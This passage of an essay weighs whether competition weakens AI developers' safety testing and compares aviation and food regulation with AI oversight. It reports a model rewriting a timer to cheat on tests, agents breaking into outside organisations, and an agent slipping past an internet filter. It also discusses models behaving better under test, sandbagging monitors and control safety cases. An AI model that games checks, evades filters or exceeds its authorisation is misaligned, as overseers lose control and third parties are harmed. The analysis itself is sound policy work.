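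OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o on 8 August, almost three months after releasing the model. The delay does not mean that the testing was poor, but the public was using the model all that time before outsiders could read the full results.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much larger cut. OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said that tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) adds that a former OpenAI researcher had recently warned of an arms race. Unlike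 the GPT-4o story, this one names the rivals, although its sources are anonymous.

OpenAI had committed to testing its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning them. This means training a model further on specialised material to find out how dangerous a determined person could make it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for anything newer. Some tests also used a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of the model, instead of the version that went on sale.

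OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may well partly explain the faster testing, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it does not explain why OpenAI would leave out the fine-tuning.

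METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had three weeks rather than "days" to test o3 before its release, The Decoder reported separately. In that time, it caught the model cheating in roughly 1–2% of test cases. For instance, when asked to make a program run fast, the model rewrote the clock that timed the program. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own results and decided that o3 was below the "high" level in OpenAI's three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

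A few months later, METR examined GPT-5 before its release, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the exercise as a big step forward. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in its measurements, and METR used another AI system to read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. The o3 episode is therefore weak evidence of a trend, though it is fair evidence of one hurried release under competition, whose explanation is disputed.

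### Promises that depend on rivals

Four days after Semafor's article, OpenAI issued a new version of its rules, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came with an announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that describes what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to:

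- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment in public;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That change has no obvious connection with rivals, but the clause plainly does, because a company without competitors would have no use for it.

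The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but OpenAI has not yet weakened them under it. Its conditions also require more than a rival having weaker safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and the third condition is hard to meet honestly, because if a rival has just released something dangerous, a second company with weaker safeguards will usually add to the danger. A defender of the clause could reply that strict safeguards do little good once anyone can get the same help elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single recipe that is already public, but less reasonable for a model that is easier to use or better at the task than the rival's.

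Anthropic made the more striking change by dropping its pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, relies instead on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company was choosing flexibility over binding itself in advance.

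Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that with AI advancing so fast, it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes the company's second reason, that policy-makers had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway in Washington. The two reasons are linked, because a federal rule that bound everyone would have removed the problem of acting alone.

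PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the main argument of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This goes further than the two-firm example, in which a firm that tests alone still halves the harm to outsiders. Anthropic's argument also assumes that its customers would move to more dangerous products, and that careful developers do useful safety research at the frontier that they could not do if they fell behind. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are also convenient for a company that wants to continue.

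Anthropic weakened its promise to pause while rivals were advancing, and one of its executives named those rivals as a reason. Companies rarely state a cause so openly, but executives have an interest in which cause they give, and blaming competition sounds better than citing revenue. A weaker promise to pause also doesn't necessarily mean less testing, and the new policy added duties as well as removing one.

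### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, three AI companies each held back a product while their rivals went ahead, so competitive pressure does not always prevail.

OpenAI held back the most. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

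The second pause came in September, after an agent in training slipped past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

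Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A month earlier, according to the Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

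The companies presented all of these as their own decisions. But most came after something had gone wrong, and a company whose software has just broken into somebody else's computers has lawyers, customers and politicians to think about. Its response may be sensible, but it is little evidence of how much safety checking the company did before the incident.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample to the idea that companies always put competition ahead of safety. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of what it found in its own tests, even though Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 less than a week earlier. A believer in premise 2 can answer that OpenAI made the decision in the middle of a crisis, when another accident would have been unusually damaging. That is probably right, but it also shows that the damage an accident would do to a company can outweigh the advantage of releasing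 early.

It is less clear whether the delays made any company fall behind its rivals. Two weeks is short compared with the months it takes to develop a frontier model, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its first pause. The companies also held back at around the same time, so each gave up less than it would have by stopping alone. None of these episodes was the much harder test of a long delay by one company while its rivals continued at full speed, with no recent accident to explain it.

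### Scores from outside

A scorecard applies the same questions to every company, which makes it harder to pick only the episodes that suit an argument. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its fourth edition, for summer 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether staff can safely report a problem. Researchers collected public documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, against a fixed standard. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators. A company's final score is the average of its six area scores, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

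| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
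| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for the possibility that people lose control of very powerful AI. The table leaves out the other three areas, which are current harms, governance and information sharing.

Four companies (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) got a lower overall grade than in the winter 2025 edition, Meta got a higher one, and three kept the same grade, while Mistral is new to the index. Small changes could easily be noise, because the panel had gained a member and its grades are judgements. Cumming (2025) made much the same complaint about the gap between companies' words and practice when announcing the winter edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

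The panel's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger line. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause alone with a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. The panel also found that, across developers, strict rules lapse when competitors do not follow similar ones. If each company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them.

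The panel also found gaps in testing, although a gap is not necessarily a cut:

- No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, some volunteers attempt a task related to a weapon with the model's help and others attempt it without, so that researchers can measure the difference.
- Almost no company had a truly independent check of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered their outside testers payment.
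- OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.
- OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure that ties a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

The ranking gives mixed evidence about whether competition weakens safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete fiercely with one another yet have the best scores, which suggests that rivalry alone does not explain poor safety. But many of the low scorers are behind in capability, and in the laboratory experiment described in the previous section, people who were behind made more unsafe choices. Much of the pattern may exist because the leaders are rich, have large safety teams and publish a lot, and the index rewards publication.

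The Future of Life Institute itself concedes that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Part of that fall may be due to its not answering. The four companies with no published framework of their own are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The panel gave some of them a little credit for their safety teams or for signing shared commitments.

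The institute is also an advocacy group, chaired by Max Tegmark, rather than a neutral body. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are known for worrying about advanced AI. It also reports a complaint from Mistral, which lets customers download and alter its models. Mistral said the index penalises this approach, in which each customer builds its own controls and anyone can examine the model. The complaint has some merit when the customer is a bank that adds safeguards, but less when it is a criminal who removes them.

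The Future of Life Institute intends the index to counter competitive pressure by making companies worry about their reputations. Tegmark told Axios that it was already affecting discussions inside the companies. If he is right, the index is a mild form of the penalty needed in the two-firm example, though a C+ hurts a company far less than a lost product launch.

### What people inside the companies say

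Several insiders, who know things that scorecards can't measure, say the pressure is real. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made things even harder. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) pairs the remark with the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic that month. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values, and that the organisation constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He did not say that this pressure came from competitors.

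In July, Demis Hassabis warned that an intense commercial and geopolitical race was making AI's risks worse and that developers were not giving themselves the time and space to get it right, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). A company that fears China as well as its American rivals might hurry even if every other American company slowed down, and a purely national regulator could not remove that geopolitical pressure.

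That July, employees signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By then the companies had already called for restraint in general terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other. Like Hassabis, they would stop only if other leading developers did too, under terms that everyone could verify. No company agreed to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

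Someone caught in a prisoner's dilemma would talk this way, but so would someone who did not want to pause and knew that the conditions would never be met. A company would give better evidence of its willingness to pause by funding ways to verify a pause or supporting a binding rule that would hurt its own business. The reviewers were sceptical, finding that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their commercial conduct and their positions on legislation.

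The warnings can also be read more cynically. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Anthropic's account of a cyberattack carried out with AI. He accused people of wanting regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. He said they were frightening legislators into rules that would eliminate freely downloadable models. Meta had released such models, so LeCun had an interest too. His suspicion is a reason to discount what executives say about their rivals, but it does not explain well why employees would resign to their own detriment.

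In September, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and offered Meta's own delay as an example, according to ETV Bharat. If companies can and do hold back dangerous models on their own, premise 2 is weaker than its supporters think. But one delay doesn't show that Meta would do the same when it had a lot to lose. Meta is also one of the four companies whose pause commitments have weakened, according to the index.

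### Telling competition from other causes

The evidence that competition has affected companies' safety promises is much stronger than the evidence that it has affected their safety work. Under OpenAI's clause, the company may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour, and Anthropic cited its competitors as a reason for dropping a pledge. In practice, the clearest case is o3, where anonymous insiders blamed competition and the company credited automation. There were also signs of hurry with GPT-4o, but no rival was named as the cause. The gaps recorded in the index could come from competition, but also from thrift, unsettled science, or managers who believe the risks are small.

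Rose reduced this difficulty by comparing each airline with itself in good and bad years. Researchers could do the same for AI developers if they had each release's original test plan, the days and staff hours testers actually used, any tests dropped, and every change to the launch date. They could then compare these records with rivals' model release dates.

Suppose a company plans 30 days of testing for each model. If it spends an average of 28 days when no rival has released anything in the past month, and 12 days when one has, competition is the likely cause of the shorter testing. If it spends 12 days in both cases, the cause is something else, perhaps better software or a small budget. A record of which tests the company dropped would help distinguish between those two, since better software should make tests faster without eliminating any.

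A model that a company uses only internally is the nearest equivalent in AI to the New York test sites that had no customers to lose. If rivals' releases shortened the testing of products but not of internal models, that would be strong evidence against explanations that don't involve competition. The comparison would be less reliable than in New York, because an internal model that writes software can help a company release its next product sooner.

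There would also be far less data. Bennett and colleagues had 28 million car tests, while the index covers nine companies that each release a few major models a year. Several years of records might reveal a large effect but would probably miss a small one. The companies already have most of this information in their calendars and test logs, but they have little reason to give it to a critic, and four of the nine did not even answer the institute's survey. A regulator with the power to demand the logs could start the comparison immediately.

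## How aircraft are certified, and what certifying an AI model would take

Aircraft makers must show a regulator their test records. Before Boeing could deliver its 787 Dreamliner to airlines, it had to agree with the Federal Aviation Administration on the tests it would run and then hand over the results. The FAA approved the aircraft in August 2011 and grounded it in January 2013, so the 787 illustrates both what certification can do and what it can miss.

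### The 787, from application to grounding

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process of getting both into seven phases.

Early on, the FAA and the maker settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. Most of the rules come from published standards, but a new technology may need special conditions. Boeing first told the FAA in 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. These batteries hold a lot of energy for their weight but can overheat and burn. The existing rules did not deal with that danger well, so in 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the 787 that required the battery's design to rule out an uncontrolled rise in temperature. According to an FAA order (2010), the two sides handle disputed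 points of this kind by writing an "issue paper" that records the negotiation and its outcome.

The maker then drafts certification plans that describe how it will show that the design complies with each rule, whether by test, calculation, inspection or simulation. The FAA agrees to the plans in advance, which makes it harder for the maker to switch to an easier test later.

Boeing also had to do a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways each system could fail, consider what would happen to the aircraft and the people on it, and give each failure a severity class. More severe failures have to be rarer. AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* reported that Boeing estimated a battery would release smoke once in 10 million flight hours, and that the FAA accepted the figure. Boeing also considered whether one overheating cell could set off its neighbours. It ruled this out without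 including the supporting analysis in its safety assessment, so neither its own engineers nor the FAA's looked closely at the possibility, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014).

In the test phase, the FAA inspects prototypes to check that they match the drawings, and it oversees the test flights. In one ground test, Boeing bent the wings of a 787 upwards by about 25 feet, under 1.5 times the heaviest load it expected in service. Boeing employees authorised by the FAA did many of the checks, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two 737 MAX crashes. For the production certificate, the FAA audits the factory's quality controls, because even a safe design can be built badly.

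The FAA can still act on safety problems in an aircraft after approving it. If it learns of a danger, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft of that type. On 7 January 2013, at Boston, a battery caught fire in a parked 787 that Japan Airlines had owned for 18 days (NTSB, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire*, 2014). On 16 January, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery warning. The FAA then grounded the 787, the first time it had grounded a line of aircraft since 1979 (Scientific American, *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*).

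Both failures came within the type's first 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two failures that early would have been about one in 20,000. AVweb's *NTSB Recommends Changes In Battery Certification* reported that the aircraft could fly again from April, after the FAA approved a modification. The new design put the battery in a steel box that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside.

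The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, blamed Boeing and a supplier for poor design, manufacturing and testing, and the FAA for failing to identify the defects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014). The FAA had known about the batteries for seven years before it approved the aircraft, and had written a rule against exactly what happened. But nobody died, and the FAA grounded the aircraft nine days after the first fire.

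### The one-in-a-billion target

The FAA sorts failures by their effects and sets a maximum rate for each class. The rates and descriptions in this table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last two columns come from DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software that the FAA accepts.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
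|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, perhaps injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

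The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators reasoned roughly as follows:

- Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
- About a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so such faults should cause no more than one accident in 10 million hours.
- An aircraft might have up to 100 separate ways to fail catastrophically, so each one could have a hundredth of that allowance.

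The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft that follow this method have proved acceptably safe. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that a failure this rare would happen to any of them.

An aircraft maker cannot rely on a low calculated probability of failure alone. The failure of a single part must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the calculation does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

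DO-178C's levels determine how much work programmers must do and document, but they don't set a failure rate for the software. At level A, for example, programmers have to connect every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, they must test that gaining height alone stops the alarm, and that lowering the wheels alone does too.

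### Why testing cannot prove it

Suppose that a system has a probability p of failing in any given hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

(1 − p)^n

For 95% confidence, the test has to be so long that a system with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, when p is small,

n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To show that a system fails less than once in 100 hours, a tester needs about 300 hours without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate those hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

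Littlewood and Strigini reach an equally discouraging answer with Bayesian statistics, which accounts for what an observer believed before the test. If someone with no prior opinion watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, the odds are even that it will last another 1,000. The program must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds of lasting a billion more. An observer can reach that conclusion sooner only if other evidence gives them strong reasons to trust the program.

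Programmers can fix faults as they find them, but later fixes improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test records of a military-style command and control system between its 40th failure and its 130th. The average time between failures became 3.6 times longer, but the total running time grew almost twelvefold. Testing often reveals the most troublesome faults early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

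### What aviation relies on instead

Redundancy lets a manufacturer replace a test too long to run with several shorter ones. If an aircraft has two separate systems for the same job, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Confirming a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing, which a manufacturer can do by running many copies on the ground. But multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. They are not independent if a fire can burn through both sets of wires, or if one battery cell can heat its neighbours.

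Two copies of a program share the same faults, so they are no safer than one. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, having separate teams each write their own version made systems more reliable, but much less so than if the versions had failed independently, because different programmers get the same hard problems wrong.

Engineers can also rely on known physics. A wing that survives one and a half times its heaviest expected load will almost certainly survive an ordinary one, because more load means more strain. Engineers can't draw the same kind of conclusion from software tests, because a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that looks no different from the others.

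For complex systems, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible and accepts evidence about how the maker developed them, such as compliance with the software standard DO-178C. But a good process gives less assurance than its users might hope. Even if all ten programs produced by a method were excellent, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next will fall short, assuming nobody knew anything about the method beforehand. They criticized DO-178C's predecessor for requiring a very low failure probability and then settling for something weaker because nobody could prove it. According to *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

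Service history fills some of the remaining gap. Makers prefer small changes to designs that have already flown for years, and each flight adds to the evidence. But this evidence accumulates slowly. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to reach 3 billion hours. After 30 years with no catastrophic failure, the same fleet would have shown only that the rate was below about one in 30 million hours. Designers therefore aim for one in a billion without proving that an aircraft meets it.

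Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini still thought that their conclusion held, as they wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They were dismayed that the industry had collected so little evidence on which practices worked. They noticed that some defenders of the standard had begun to quote them to argue that, if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion, the standard is right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty remains, and that people who decide whether to use a system should know about it.

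The British nuclear industry was more cautious. Under its guidelines in the early 1990s, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needed better protection had to have separate safeguards.

### Who deserves the credit for safe flying

Flying has become much safer under this system. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, found that worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a flight in 1968–77. In 2018–22, it was one in 13.7 million, a nearly fortyfold improvement.

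Some of the improvement in aircraft safety would have happened without a regulator. Engines have become much more reliable, which airlines wanted anyway because a broken engine means a cancelled flight. Airlines also lose money after a crash, but the modest falls in share price that Rose reported could hardly explain such a large improvement.

In 2018–22, passengers in the group of countries with the worst safety records were about 36 times as likely to die on a flight as those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly Boeings and Airbuses, so aircraft design cannot explain the difference. Weaker oversight probably explains part of it, but the countries with poor records also tend to be poorer and have worse airports.

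The effects of regulation and technology are also hard to separate. Don Bateman, an engineer at an electronics company, invented a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Airlines were free to buy it, but the FAA required it on large airliners only after a jet hit a ridge near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Both the engineer and the rule deserve credit, and there is no obvious way to divide it.

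Regulation has probably contributed a good deal to air safety, mainly by making every airline adopt practices that the most careful airlines and their suppliers had already worked out. The sharp fall in deaths on commuter airlines after the FAA tightened their rules is consistent with this. But nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from regulation, and type certification accounts for only part of it, since pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also improved.

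### The same sum for an AI model

Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that an AI model does something seriously harmful in fewer than one in a million uses. The formula requires about 3 million test uses without a failure. If each use takes 10 seconds, a thousand copies of the model can finish in a little more than eight hours, far faster than any aircraft maker could run that many tests.

It is harder to decide whether each answer was harmful. A person who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, so the developer would probably have to use another AI model as the judge. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem for ordinary software in 2011. Fast computers make very long tests practical, but the main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and whatever decides that an output is correct, can be trusted.

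The formula also holds only if the test uses resemble real ones. Customers may ask for things the testers never thought of, and some will try to make the model misbehave. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, an attacker who knows how to look for it will find it much sooner than by chance. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better than in ordinary use, so a certificate may be weak evidence of how they behave afterwards.

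Even a true failure rate of one in a million may be too high. If people use a model a billion times a day, it will fail a thousand times a day. That might be tolerable if a failure meant a wrong date in an essay, but not if it meant usable instructions for making a pathogen. To reduce failures to one every ten days, the rate would have to be one in 10 billion, and the test would need 30 billion uses without a failure.

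### How a model differs from an airliner

An airliner has a narrow job. Its flight manual limits how the crew may fly it, and its essential systems have to work within those limits, even in turbulence and lightning. A general-purpose model has no such limits. A regulator could certify it for one stated use, such as summarising medical notes, which would make the hazards and the tests far more manageable. But that certification would not help with a model that a criminal downloads, or one that a developer sells for general use.

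AI also lacks an agreed scale of harm. Any aircraft engineer can look up whether a failure is major or hazardous, whereas each AI developer writes its own definitions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). This threshold measures the size of the training run and does not distinguish a small harm from a catastrophe. A regulator could borrow aviation's classes for deaths and injuries fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble placing election fraud or a gradual loss of trust on the same scale.

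Kierans and colleagues recommend the documentation and outside checks in aviation's software rules as a model for AI. AI developers could document more, but DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, depends on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can identify the ones that make it refuse to help build a bomb. When the 787's battery failed, investigators could take it apart and find the damaged cells. AI researchers can sometimes find what inside a model produced a bad answer, but they understand models far less well than mechanics understand batteries.

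Whenever a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it must at least check whether the aircraft's safety assessment still applies, and a major change needs separate approval, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. The same rule could work for AI, but the checks and approvals would have to be much faster. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer changes the model or the software around it, or people start using it differently. They propose that every finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Small updates could then go through automated checks, while a new model or a serious incident would lead to a full review.

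Timing is a bigger difficulty, because an AI model can be dangerous while its developer is still building it. An unfinished aircraft can kill its test pilots, but it poses little threat to people in another country. Kierans and colleagues give the examples of a thief stealing an unreleased model to develop weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. They also worry about companies using their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of sight of any regulator. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a certificate required only before a sale would have come too late. To prevent such events, a regulator would have to examine the developer's security and working practices well before there was a product to certify.

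*A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) found that standards for certifying AI in aircraft were still under development. The European aviation regulator published its first guidance, for simpler uses of machine learning, in 2021, and its guidance for fully autonomous systems is not due until 2028.

### Safety cases as a substitute

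If nobody can write a detailed rulebook for AI models, a regulator can ask each developer for a safety case and then look for flaws in it. Marcus recommended this kind of structured argument to the senators. Safety cases are well established in nuclear power, and Britain extended them to offshore oil after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence. Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) showed how this might work in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a collaboration between Britain's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The main claim in their example is that a model does not add unacceptably to the danger of cyberattacks. To support it, the developer would have to argue that:

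- it has identified the kinds of attack that matter;
- its test tasks are no harder than the important steps in those attacks;
- the model failed the tasks, even when skilled people tried to get the best out of it.

This argument fails once a model can do the tasks. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) therefore presents a different one. Its example is a company that uses an AI agent internally and needs to show that the agent will not leak secret data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak the data, and the company measures how often its monitoring stops them. The company has to show only that its safeguards would hold even if the agent were untrustworthy. The British nuclear guidelines similarly did not allow a plant's safety to depend on nearly perfect software.

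Institutes have mostly published templates and sketches for imaginary situations. Developers have gone further with real models. Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini models were not yet capable of serious scheming against their developers. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging the company's work was very low but not zero, and METR reviewed the report. These documents are closer to what a regulator would need, but each developer decided for itself what would count as safe enough.

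Kierans and colleagues think that a better understanding of AI risks has made it easier to bring safety cases over from the nuclear industry. That may be true of the format, but the evidence to put in a safety case is still weak. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that people often combine test results, a good process and past experience in an informal and unconvincing way. Even combining them rigorously strengthens the conclusion only moderately. Much of the evidence would also come from the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

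In 2006 a British military Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the fire hazard but didn't. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A developer whose model has served millions of customers without a disaster could easily make the same mistake. The regulator would need experts who could find the weak step in the developer's argument and had good reason to look for it.

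## How food and drugs are controlled, and which method suits AI

American companies launch thousands of new foods a year. Unlike aircraft designs, which need a type certificate, most of these foods go on sale without any official having examined them. The law concentrates on how companies make food. They have to control known dangers and keep records, inspectors check the premises, and unsafe food has to come off the shelves. This is process control, in which a regulator oversees how a firm makes and monitors its products without approving each one before sale.

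The FDA oversees most American food, but it regulates medicines in nearly the opposite way, approving each new drug separately. "An FDA for AI" could therefore mean either of two very different regulators. Carpenter and Ezell point out that people who use the phrase nearly always mean the drug version.

### Cooked chicken, step by step

If a factory makes 10,000 packs of cooked chicken for sandwiches and ten contain Salmonella, a laboratory that tests 60 packs at random has about a 6% chance of finding a contaminated one. For a 95% chance, it would have to open about 2,600 packs, which the factory could not then sell.

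Pillsbury, an American flour company, ran into this problem in the 1960s when it was making food for astronauts. With NASA and the US Army it developed a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP, which controls the cooking instead of testing the packs. In the chicken factory it works like this:

1. The company lists the hazards. Raw chicken can carry Salmonella, for example, and some other bacteria form spores that survive cooking and multiply if the meat cools slowly.
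2. It finds the critical control points, the steps where it can remove a hazard or keep it in check. For Salmonella this is the oven, and for the spores it is the chiller.
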